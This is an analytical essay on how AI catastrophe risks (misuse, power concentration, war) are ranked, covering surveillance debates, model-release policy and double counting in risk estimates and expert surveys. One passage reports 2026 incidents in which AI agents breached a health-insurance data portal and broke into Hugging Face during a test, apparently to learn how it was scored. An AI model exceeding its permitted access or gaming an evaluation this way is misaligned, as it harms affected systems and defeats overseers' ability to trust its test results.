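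Bostrom argues that if a pathogen made in any one country could kill billions, every state would have to adopt surveillance or some equally reliable safeguard. A state that refused in order to protect privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists. The United States invaded Afghanistan for sheltering terrorists, so a campaign for universal surveillance might itself cause wars. Bostrom adds that better domestic control may make wars worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

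The paper is mainly about what safety would require, but it also contains a forecast about the second step of the chain. Bostrom expects that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such visible disasters, the will to act might never appear. Societies could also drift into total surveillance without any attack, because it was convenient.

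### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The vulnerable world hypothesis may be false. Bostrom calls it an open question and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. There may also be good defences against some dangerous inventions. Better vaccines and air filters could end the danger from engineered pathogens without mass surveillance, although Amodei expects defence to lag behind attack in biology because pathogens spread by themselves.

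Surveillance would also have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, might commit mass destruction whatever the penalty. A system that caught 99% of them would still miss about 80, each of whom might destroy a city. If it also wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom expects frightened people to accept that ratio.

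The most serious risk comes from the people who run the system. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views. He also acknowledges that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In his imagined panopticon, AI and human supervisors watch the officers, but if the AI is obedient, this protects citizens only as long as the people who control the AI want it to. Bostrom deliberately says very little about such drawbacks because they are already well known. He therefore gives a reason for surveillance and global governance without claiming that it outweighs the dangers.

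More limited measures would concentrate less power. Bostrom suggests background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Amodei wants a legal requirement that companies screen orders for synthetic genes, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Screening gene orders would make some attacks harder without giving anyone access to citizens' private messages.

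### Overreaction and mission creep

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that AI-driven terrorism could kill millions, but that overreacting to the risk could lead towards "an autocratic surveillance state". Amodei doesn't explain in detail how overreaction would have this effect. The warning fits the essay's approach to regulation, which is to start with transparency rules and add narrowly targeted laws as evidence of danger grows.

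Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* does describe the steps, in a scenario called "Freedom in Security". It begins with near-misses involving both rogue AI and misuse. In 2035 Western countries replace NATO with a new alliance, PLATO, to protect the world against both. As the threat of mass terror attacks grows, its members gradually give up personal freedoms for security. They also build AI persuasion tools to counter hostile propaganda, but the tools begin to distort the governments' own decisions. A surveillance system meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

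Martin calls this "mission creep", the gradual extension of a programme beyond its original purpose. Trujillo and Hitler were looking for a pretext, but nobody in this scenario needs to be. Because the surveillance is needed at first, a critic who demands its abolition will seem reckless, and there may be no single moment when an honest official can say it has gone too far. A fixed expiry date would help only if legislators were willing to let the powers expire while some danger remained.

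Martin rates the plausibility of totalitarian scenarios as low, because totalitarian states have been rare and he sees no good evidence that AI will give them an extreme advantage. He considers a mild increase in authoritarianism more plausible. He bases his ratings on intuition and doesn't claim they are rigorous, but they are consistent with the research on emergencies, where new powers are common and complete collapse is much less common. He notes that protecting people from terrorists and protecting them from surveillance can require policies that seem contradictory.

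### Keeping the strongest models from the public

AI companies face a smaller version of this conflict whenever they decide who may use a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of its most capable new models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

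Holding a model back can prevent misuse by the public, but it also lets the developer decide who benefits from the model. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. If everyone can use it, criminals can too. If only the developer, a few banks and an intelligence agency can use it, criminals will find fewer flaws, but the agency will be able to break into systems whose owners lack a comparable tool to defend them.

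Such a restriction concentrates more power the longer it lasts and the further the model is ahead of what others can buy. A two-month lead over a competitor's public model may matter little, but a year's lead could matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly, and would come close to the exclusive access that Forethought fears could help a few people carry out a coup. A company could also lengthen its lead by using an unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The delay is short, and the company can abandon the experiment whenever it likes.

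Instead of withholding a model, a company can filter its answers. Anthropic uses a second AI system, a classifier, to detect and block answers that would help with biological weapons. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. If filters work well enough, they reduce both misuse and the concentration of access, because the company can let the public use a strong model for nearly everything else. But the company still decides what to block and can keep an unfiltered version for itself. Amodei also worries that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money, and thinks that fully defending against the danger may require government action.

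A government could require companies to restrict their models to trusted users, or could choose those users itself. If the rules were public, outsiders could then challenge a company's choices, but officials might favour their own agencies and political allies.

### What governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

The AI security incidents of 2026 show how governments react to alarming news about AI, which is only weak evidence about how they would react to a massacre. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In July, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the main motive of the agents in the July break-in seemed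 to be to learn how the test was scored. Nobody is known to have ordered either break-in or to have died as a result. The incidents were not terrorism, nor were they misuse, because the agents weren't obedient AI.

The responses mostly relied on existing institutions. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. A court will decide the case, and if the state wins, OpenAI may have to pay or change its practices. Australia's prime minister called the Medicare breach "completely unacceptable", and Information Age reported in November that the country was planning a crackdown on AI.

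Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Under the AI Act, the Commission can inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. The act gives a central authority power over AI companies, but legislators passed it in 2024, two years before the incidents. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. A government using the incidents to escape legal limits would be unlikely to wait for lawyers to settle that question.

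President Trump announced a US "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the country's largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

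A task force doesn't centralise power by consulting people, but it can recommend measures that do. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* reports that Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". This makes a sweeping takeover of AI companies seem unlikely for now, but a catastrophic attack could quickly change the president's mind. The choice of Clayton also shows that an institution created in response to an emergency can take on work far from its original purpose. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence because intelligence agencies had failed to share what they knew before September 2001, and 22 years later its holder is helping to lead American policy on AI.

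## When does a ranking count one causal chain twice?

An author could list an attack that leads to dictatorship under misuse, because it began with people using AI to kill, or under power concentration, because of how it ended. Listing it under both causes double counting only if someone counts the catastrophe in full under each heading and then treats the figures as if they could be added. How much this matters for AI depends on how many catastrophes would involve more than one of the dangers, which nobody knows, but an invented example with fixed numbers can show the effect of each way of counting.

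### A thousand invented futures

Imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, all with obedient AI. A catastrophe happens in 130 of them:

| What happens | Futures | Dangers involved, in order |
|---|---|---|
| An attack alone | 20 | Misuse |
| An attack that leads to dictatorship | 30 | Misuse, power |
| A power grab alone | 20 | Power |
| A war begun from fear of a rival's dominance | 30 | Power, war |
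| A war with other causes | 20 | War |
| State misuse that becomes a power grab and then a war | 10 | Misuse, power, war |

"Power" means power concentration, including power grabs and, in the wars started out of fear, the expectation that a rival will dominate. All 130 catastrophes are equally bad, and each comes at the last step of its chain. Every link is necessary, so the dictatorship would not have happened without the attack, nor the war without the fear.

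The attacks that lead to dictatorship kill a few hundred people each, too few to count as catastrophes by themselves. If such an attack instead killed two million people and the dictatorship then killed two million others, there would be two catastrophes. A ranking would be right to list the first under misuse and the second under power concentration, because it would not be counting the same deaths twice.

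An author who wants to rank the three dangers now needs a counting rule. Four possible rules give these results:

| Counting rule | Misuse | Power | War | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 60 | 50 | 20 | 130 |
| Last step | 20 | 50 | 60 | 130 |
| Involvement | 60 | 90 | 60 | 210 |
| Equal sharing | 38.3 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 130 |

Every row covers the same futures, but the leading danger depends on how credit is assigned. Misuse leads if each catastrophe is credited to the danger that started it, because misuse started 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 of them. War leads if each is credited to the danger that finished it. Power concentration leads whether the dangers in a chain each get full credit or split it equally.

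The first-cause rule suits someone who wants to stop trouble early. Official death statistics use a rule like this. The World Health Organization defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it, so if an old man breaks his hip in a fall and then dies of pneumonia, statisticians record a death from a fall. But people can disagree about where a chain starts. Suppose the attackers in 20 of the 60 misuse futures turned to violence because an unchecked regime had left them no peaceful way to oppose it. An analyst could move those 20 futures to power concentration, which would then lead misuse by 70 to 40.

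The last-step rule is more useful to people who have to deal with the damage. Hospital planners need to know how many catastrophes will reach them as wars and how many as epidemics, whatever started them. The rule is also fairly easy to apply, since historians agree more often about how people died than about why. But it would mislead a funder, because only 20 catastrophes count as misuse under it, even though misuse started 40 others.

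### Why the figures can exceed the total

Involvement counts sum to 210 although there are only 130 catastrophes. Epidemiologists have long had the same experience with the attributable fraction, which is meant to measure how much of a disease is due to one cause. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as

$$\frac{P(D) - P(D \mid \bar{E})}{P(D)},$$

where *P(D)* is the risk of disease in the whole population and *P(D | Ē)* is the risk among people who weren't exposed to the cause. One can do a similar calculation for the invented futures. The risk of catastrophe is 0.13. If power concentration and the fear of it were impossible, only the 20 attacks alone and the 20 wars with other causes would remain, so the risk would be 0.04. The attributable fraction for power is therefore (0.13 − 0.04) / 0.13, or about 69%. Misuse and war get about 46% each,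 and the three fractions sum to just over 160%.

Attributable fractions can correctly sum to more than 100%. Levine explains that a case of disease often needs several causes, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. A heart attack that needed both high blood pressure and high cholesterol is attributable to each. Rowe, Powell and Flanders made the same point in a 2004 article on why these fractions can sum to more than one. Mason and Tu (2008) report in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* that Rowe and colleagues noted that the calculation counts people with both risk factors twice.

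Mason and Tu also give a real example from Coughlin and colleagues' study of childhood astrocytoma, a brain tumour. Birth weight and the mother's consumption of processed lunch meat together had an attributable fraction of 79.1%. Their separate fractions, each adjusted for the other factor, were 55.8% and 52.1%, which sum to 107.9%, so statistical adjustment doesn't always remove the overlap.

Overlap can create more chances for prevention. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, points out that when several causes combine, health services can choose where to intervene. In the 30 futures where an attack leads to dictatorship, a government could screen orders for synthetic genes to prevent the attack, or a court could strike down the emergency law afterwards. Either would be enough to prevent the dictatorship. An involvement count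 gives both measures full credit, which is correct if the question is what each could achieve alone.

However, a broad definition can inflate an involvement count. Levine's extreme example is that being over 15, if treated as a risk factor, could have an attributable fraction of 100% for breast cancer. Power concentration has a milder version of this problem, because its 90 futures include 30 wars begun from fear of a dominance that may never have come about. If the category covered only power that somebody actually gained, its count would fall to 60 and the three dangers would tie.

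### Sharing the credit

An author who needs figures that sum to the true total, for example to draw a pie chart, can divide each catastrophe equally among the dangers in its chain. An attack that leads to dictatorship then counts as half a catastrophe for misuse and half for power concentration, and each danger in the longest chain gets a third. The total for misuse is 20 + 15 + 3.3 = 38.3.

In this example, equal sharing gives the same result as the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what several players achieve together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, contrasts this method with counterfactual impact, the value of the world with somebody in it minus its value without them. An involvement count is the same comparison applied to dangers. Sempere argues that the Shapley value works better when several people contribute to one result, because counterfactual impact can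 then lead to paradoxes.

To calculate the Shapley value, one removes the three dangers one at a time and credits each with the catastrophes that its removal prevents. The credit depends on the order, so one repeats this for all six orders and takes the average:

| Order of removal | Misuse | Power | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse, power, war | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Misuse, war, power | 60 | 20 | 50 |
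| Power, misuse, war | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| Power, war, misuse | 20 | 90 | 20 |
| War, misuse, power | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| War, power, misuse | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Average | 38.3 | 53.3 | 38.3 |

Removing the dangers in the order misuse, power concentration, war gives the same figures as the first-cause rule, and removing them in the reverse order gives the same figures as the last-step rule. Both rules are therefore special cases of removing dangers one after another. The Shapley value gives every order equal weight.

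Epidemiologists use this method too. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* says that Eide and Gefeller proposed in 1995 removing exposures in every possible order and averaging the results. In one of their examples, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%, so removing smoking first leaves only 10% for dust.

Mason and Tu prefer to credit causes in the order they occur. If smoking in pregnancy leads to low birth weight, which leads to an intellectual disability, their method first credits smoking with everything it brings about, then credits birth weight with whatever is left. This makes sense when the order is known, as it is for a pregnancy. It is harder to defend for AI, since a power grab could come before or after a war.

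Levine cites the statistician Kempthorne, who argued in 1978 that dividing up causation is meaningless when several forces together determine an outcome. This seems right for a chain in which every link is necessary. If the dictatorship required both the attack and the emergency law, asking which contributed more makes no sense, and giving each half the credit is only a convention. A second essay called *Shapley values* concedes that there is no mathematically correct way to assign credit, but recommends the method for its common-sense properties.

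Under this convention, merging misuse and power concentration into one category would also raise war's share from 38.3 to 40, even though the wars themselves would be unchanged. A bigger practical problem is that shares don't predict how many catastrophes a measure would prevent. Removing power concentration alone would prevent 90, and no order of removal in the table gives it 53.

### When a blocked chain finds another route

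Even the figure of 90 holds only if nothing replaces what was removed. Epidemiologists call patients "doomed" if they would have become ill through some other mechanism without the exposure. Columbia Public Health explains that such cases make it impossible to estimate directly how many illnesses an exposure caused. A future is doomed in the same sense if substitution occurs, meaning that one chain is blocked but the catastrophe still happens by another route.

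Terrorists have substituted one kind of attack for another. Hijackings fell sharply after American airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but hostage-takings that didn't involve aircraft became more common. Rulers also substitute one opportunity for another, as Trujillo did when a hurricane served him as well as an attack would have. Substitution is most likely when somebody already wants the outcome and is only waiting for an opportunity.

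Suppose that in the invented futures:

- half of the 30 rulers who used an attack to become dictators would have found another pretext;
- 10 of the 30 states that went to war from fear of a rival's dominance would have fought that rival over something else;
- in 20 of those 30 wars, the rival really would have gone on to dominate if nobody had attacked it;
- in all 10 of the longest chains, the ruler who seized power would have kept it if there had been no war.

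Removing misuse then prevents 45 catastrophes instead of 60, and removing power concentration prevents 80 instead of 90. Removing war prevents only 30 instead of 60, because in the other 30 futures somebody ends up with unchecked power if there is no war. Misuse and war tied when ranked by involvement, but removing misuse now prevents 50% more catastrophes than removing war.

Levine adds a more demanding condition, that the measure must change no other risk. Her example is obesity. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect deaths very differently from mass liposuction, even if both made people equally thin, so the number of deaths prevented by "removing obesity" depends on the method. The same is true of removing power concentration. One method might be giving everyone powerful AI, so that nobody could dominate. If this prevented 80 catastrophes but enabled 40 new terrorist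 attacks, the net benefit would be 40, slightly less than the 45 from removing misuse. Rules that stop a single official from commanding all of a country's military AI would probably not have this side effect. Some people therefore propose ranking measures instead of dangers.

### Ord's risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord deals with a similar overlap in *The Precipice* (2020). He distinguishes existential risks, which could destroy humanity or its long-term potential, from existential risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely whether or not they could cause one directly.

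In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord explains that one can divide the total risk into silos, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change. One can also cut across the silos by imagining a button that rules out war between great powers for the next century. Ord guesses that pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. Since he puts the total at one in six, the reduction is

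$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{60},$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. By comparison, he puts the risk from asteroids far below 1%. Calling war a factor therefore doesn't make it less important than the risks in the silos. Ord worries that people who care about humanity's survival will admire someone who works on asteroids and overlook someone who works on relations between China and the United States.

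Great power war is a factor in this scheme because most of its effect on humanity's survival passes through other dangers. Ord expects that without the prospect of war, countries would cooperate better and build fewer weapons. Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, describes three pathways: international tension can weaken cooperation against other risks or encourage dangerous competition, a war can cause a catastrophe directly, and a war can combine with another risk to cause one. On the direct pathway, Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* that there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with the nuclear arsenals of the time to human extinction. He now expects the arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot, so the direct pathway may become more important.

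Whether something is a risk factor depends on which catastrophe one is trying to prevent. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, a great power war could cause it directly. If it is extinction, war matters mainly because it makes other dangers more likely. Power concentration can also be either a direct cause or a risk factor, since a permanent world dictatorship might destroy humanity's potential by itself, while a shorter one might only provoke a war. A reply to the forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* gives another example: people who work on biological threats will see great power conflict as an outside factor, while people trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will see bioterrorism as one.

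Ord's idea of a risk factor can also cover wars over a dominance that never happens. He writes that even the threat of something like a breakdown in the international order may be a risk factor, since "a mere possibility can create actual global discord or panic", as quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*. Fear of a rival's AI could therefore be a risk factor even if the rival's project failed.

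The button is a way of counting by involvement, and Ord accepts that the results needn't add up to the total. Pressing the button for one factor achieves less if somebody has already pressed it for another. In the invented futures, removing war first prevents 60 catastrophes, but removing it after power concentration prevents only 20.

Ord is more sceptical about catastrophes that need two things to go wrong. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening, so the combination matters only if one event makes the other much more likely. The same arithmetic shows how much the invented example depends on causal links. It has 1,000 futures, including the peaceful ones, and misuse plays a part in 60 of them and power concentration in 90. If the two were independent, both would appear in about 0.06 × 0.09 × 1,000 = 5.4 futures, but in the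 example both appear in 40. Real links may be weaker. Governments often take new powers after an attack but seldom become dictatorships, and great powers have often declined to fight a preventive war. If the links are weaker, fewer catastrophes would involve two of the dangers, and the choice of counting rule would matter less.

### Adding, budgeting and comparing

Someone who adds the involvement counts gets 210 catastrophes in 1,000 futures, a 21% risk, when the true risk is 13%. To correct the sum, one subtracts the futures in which each pair of dangers occurs and adds back those in which all three occur:

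$$210 - 40 - 40 - 10 + 10 = 130.$$

Misuse and power concentration occur together in 40 futures, power concentration and war in 40, and misuse and war in 10. Those last 10 futures also involve power concentration. Authors who publish a probability for each danger seldom publish the overlaps. Without the overlaps, a reader can only tell that the number of futures with at least one of these dangers is between 90, the largest single figure, and 210, the sum.

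An author could avoid the problem by publishing a figure for every combination of dangers, like the list of six kinds of future above. Readers could then apply whatever counting rule they liked. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) does something similar for diseases, assigning weights that sum to 100% to different combinations of causes. However, the number of combinations grows very fast. Three dangers have seven, but the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues ranked have more than 16 million, and no expert could estimate them all.

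Dividing a budget in proportion to the figures is a separate mistake, even after the sum is corrected, because it ignores what the money could achieve. If a foundation divided $130 million among the three dangers this way, war would get $20 million by first cause, $60 million by last step, about $37 million by involvement and about $38 million by equal sharing.

*The Precipice* proposes a principle of proportionality: if a set of risks are equally tractable (equally easy to reduce), or if nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should ideally spend on each in proportion to its contribution to total risk. *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord doesn't justify the principle, and that the article he apparently took it from states it only as a conjecture. It also argues that some risks clearly differ in tractability. For example, scientists understand biological threats fairly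 well, and much of the remaining work is engineering and policy, but how to align advanced AI is much less clear.

Overlap makes the principle harder to apply, because a danger's contribution to total risk depends on which other programmes are funded. Suppose one programme would halve the number of futures with power concentration, and another would halve the number with war. Alone, they would prevent 45 and 30 catastrophes. Together they would prevent 65 instead of 75, because reducing power concentration would already have prevented some of the wars that the second programme could have stopped. Funding both can still be worthwhile, because the second programme may break a causal chain that the first fails to break. But a foundation that had already paid for the first programme should value the second at the 20 additional catastrophes it would prevent.

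It is also a mistake to compare categories counted by different rules. Experts on misuse might follow each attack forward to its consequences and report 60 catastrophes. Experts on war might include every catastrophe that ends in war, whatever started it, and also report 60. Experts on power concentration would report 50 whether they counted by first cause or by last step. A reader who compared these reports would rank power concentration last, although it comes first or second under each of the four rules. The reader would also overestimate the total risk, because the three figures sum to 170.

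It is easy to make this mistake with published estimates of the risk from great power war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe "directly due to war" in the next century between 0.05% and 2%. Ord's figure of about 1.7 percentage points falls inside that range, but it also includes catastrophes that war only makes more likely, such as one caused by an AI system that a government built in a hurry. Someone who accepted Ord's figure could consistently believe that the direct risk was much smaller than 0.05%.

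Ord's comparison of risks and factors is fair if he asks of each how much safer the world would be without it. For asteroids, counting directly and counting by removal give nearly the same figure, because very little leads up to an asteroid impact. For misuse, the last-step count in the invented example is a third of the number of catastrophes that removing misuse would prevent. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord intends his figures to show only the right order of magnitude. Tripling a figure by changing the counting rule could hardly reverse his comparison of war with asteroids, but it can easily reverse a ranking of misuse, power concentration and war if their figures are as close together as they are here.

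## Do expert surveys of AI risk double-count?

Respondents to an expert survey may count risks by different rules. Suppose a state releases an AI-designed plague during a war. One respondent may count this as misuse, another as war and another as both, and the difference will not show in the averages. A survey can prevent this by specifying where such a case belongs.

### A survey that gave the overlap to war

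In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". Three of the scenarios involved AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't want, and the other two were war and misuse.

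In the war scenario, developments in AI made a war between people worse, and the war led to a catastrophe that would not have happened without those developments. The weapons could be nuclear and didn't need to contain AI. In the misuse scenario, one or more actors caused a catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. This scenario excluded misuse in a war that AI developments had brought about.

The exception prevents double counting by assigning the overlap to war. If fear of a rival's AI leads to a war, and one side then kills most of humanity with an AI-designed pathogen, the whole catastrophe counts as war. This is only a convention, and the survey could equally have counted every catastrophe in which misuse did the killing as misuse, which would have given war a smaller share.

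The exception also leaves a small overlap between the war and misuse scenarios. Suppose two states would have fought over an island even without AI, and one of them releases the pathogen. The catastrophe fits the war scenario because it depended on AI. It also fits the misuse scenario, because the exception doesn't apply to a war that would have happened anyway. Respondents couldn't count the catastrophe twice, because they were dividing a fixed total, but they had to decide where to put it.

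The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Medians of separate answers don't have to add up to 100%. Respondents disagreed strongly, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

When the figures are this close, the ranking can depend on how overlaps are counted. Suppose a respondent counts catastrophes that involve both war and misuse only as war, and gives war 12% and misuse 10%. If the respondent thinks a third of the war catastrophes would involve misuse, counting those as misuse instead would put misuse at 14% and war at 8%.

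The survey had no scenario for power concentration, although a permanent world dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. A respondent who feared one could have put it under misuse, if the dictator used AI to seize power, or under "other". That choice could change the ranking, as the 130 invented catastrophes from the previous section show. If AI was necessary for all of them, 60 count as war and 50 as misuse under the survey's rule. The remaining 20 are power grabs that involve neither an earlier attack nor a war. Misuse leads war by 70 to 60 if respondents put these 20 under misuse, but war leads by 60 to 50 if they put them under "other".

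### How Martin re-sorted the answers

Martin published his report on AI misuse in November 2024. He started from the survey and had access to everything respondents had written about their "other" scenarios. Going by the medians, he put the combined share of war, misuse and "other" at around 40%, and set out to describe that share in more detail.

Martin left the war category unchanged and added one for totalitarianism, because some of the "other" answers described a world that AI had made very bad and too stable. So at least some respondents had put something like power concentration under "other". He also widened misuse into a category called "decay", which includes terrorism but also unreliable AI products, addictive virtual worlds and the collapse of automated infrastructure.

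Martin sorts scenarios by outcome. A scenario belongs under war if weapons drive humanity extinct in a war. It belongs under decay if weapons do so in some other context, or if AI makes civilisation much more fragile without weapons. When people survive but a permanent social order holds them back, the scenario is totalitarian if the order is obviously horrible. Otherwise it is a "non-anthropocentric disaster", such as a pleasant future for humans in which animals or conscious AI systems suffer. He leaves these disasters outside the report's scope.

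This classification puts a terrorist with a pathogen in the same category as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It also splits power concentration between two categories. A company that uses its monopoly to escape regulation counts as decay, while one that uses its AI to take over the world counts as totalitarianism. A Chinese war of world conquest also counts as totalitarianism because it would end in a global regime.

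Martin gave each scenario two scores out of 10. Plausibility is how likely the scenario is, starting from a world ten to twenty years ahead in which nearly everybody uses AI. Severity is how likely the scenario is to end in an existential catastrophe if it happens, with 10 meaning certain. For each category, the table gives his average scores and the highest product of a scenario's two scores.

| Category | Scenarios | Average plausibility | Average severity | Highest product |
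|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay | 6 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 40 (mass terror) |
| Totalitarianism | 5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 24 (mass unemployment under a hereditary elite) |
| War | 2 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 36 (US–China war with new weapons) |

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall, though he adds that mass terror "may be comparable". On average, his war scenarios are as plausible as his decay scenarios and much more severe. But mass terror has the highest product of plausibility and severity, at 5 × 8 = 40, compared with 4 × 9 = 36 for a US–China war and 5 × 7 = 35 for an accidental nuclear war between NATO and Russia. These differences are far too small to rank the scenarios reliably, since the scores come from intuition and are not probabilities. But they show that war's lead over misuse depends largely on which other scenarios are grouped with mass terror.

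Decay has a low average severity partly because it includes a rush of unreliable AI products, which scores 2, and the company monopoly, which scores 3. If mass terror had its own category, it would be roughly level with war. Martin says that mass terror shares many features with war, so it could reasonably join the war category, which would then have an average severity of 8, well above the others. His scores therefore support the view that new weapons are among the worst dangers, however one sorts them, but give much less support to the view that war is worse than misuse.

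Averages also favour narrow categories. Adding up the products instead gives decay 116, totalitarianism 75 and war 71. War comes last mainly because Martin wrote only two war scenarios. Neither method estimates total risk well. The sums depend on how many scenarios Martin thought of, and they count some chains of events more than once. In one scenario, for instance, mass terror attacks drive governments to build a permanent surveillance state.

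Martin also notes that totalitarian scenarios often involve war, and that it is hard to imagine a stable global dictatorship arising without one. Sorting scenarios by outcome counts these wars under totalitarianism. Moving the Chinese conquest scenario to the war category would add another route from war to catastrophe, but lower the category's average severity from 8 to 7.3, because he rates the conquest only 6.

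The re-sorting explains only part of the result. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 75 people which scenario had happened, assuming there had been a catastrophe, whereas one author judged how plausible each scenario was and how badly it might end. Martin also has reasons to worry about war that don't depend on the categories. Devastating wars have happened before, and there are fairly clear ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence.

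Other points in his analysis favour a different order. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, a summary of the report, software-based dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapon design may be more urgent than those that need new hardware, because they face fewer practical barriers. It also says that automating military command might reduce the risk of catastrophe in some scenarios by making decisions more considered, although it could also speed up escalation. The first point makes mass terror more worrying in the near term, and the second makes war slightly less worrying.

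### The figures from the MIT Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues collected far more detailed estimates for their ranking of 24 risks. Between September and November 2025, they asked each expert to spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. The experts did this twice for each risk, once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

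Three of the 24 risks are closest to misuse, power concentration and war. The figures in the table assume business as usual, except those in the last column.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 3.49 | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 3.47 | 11% |
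| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 3.49 | 7% |

The severity scores are almost identical and their intervals overlap heavily, so the study gives only weak grounds for ranking these risks. The intervals show roughly how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not whether the experts were counting the same catastrophes under different headings.

The 272 experts rated only risks in their own fields. Of these experts, 84 listed weapons and cyberattacks as an area of expertise, 80 listed power centralisation and 68 listed competitive dynamics. Each row therefore comes from a partly different group, and specialists may be especially worried about the danger they study. Saeri and colleagues also let all the experts choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralisation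 came second, chosen by 23.5%. Competitive dynamics was not in the top five.

The study also counts financial losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if no one dies. In a comment on weapons and cyberattacks, an expert argued that cyberattacks already do more economic damage than that each year. The chance that AI-enabled weapons will kill a million people could therefore be much lower than the 21.0%.

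The figure for power centralisation is hard to interpret for similar reasons. On the scale for harm to democracy, an authoritarian takeover is catastrophic only if it leads to "authoritarian lock-in" or the global collapse of democracy. Otherwise it is "severe", one level lower. But on the scale for harm to privacy, a total surveillance state is catastrophic. The category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and one expert commented on large companies driving AI start-ups out of business. An expert could therefore have given power centralisation a high figure without expecting anybody to gain unchecked power.

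### The missing category for war

None of the 24 definitions is about war between states. Competitive dynamics covers races between AI developers or "state-like actors", but the harm it describes comes from the unsafe systems they rush to release. Multi-agent risks include conflict, but between AI agents. A war fought with AI-controlled drones fits best under the category of weapons and cyberattacks, which includes autonomous weapons and the use of weapons to cause mass harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this category ranges from states' autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors who misuse ordinary AI tools.

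Experts mentioned the war between Russia and Ukraine under several headings in their written comments. Under dangerous capabilities, an expert estimated that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties. Under disinformation, an expert pointed to deaths from AI-assisted influence operations in the two countries. Under the loss of a shared sense of reality, an expert put the cost of the war at perhaps a trillion dollars and cited it as an example of what disagreement can cost.

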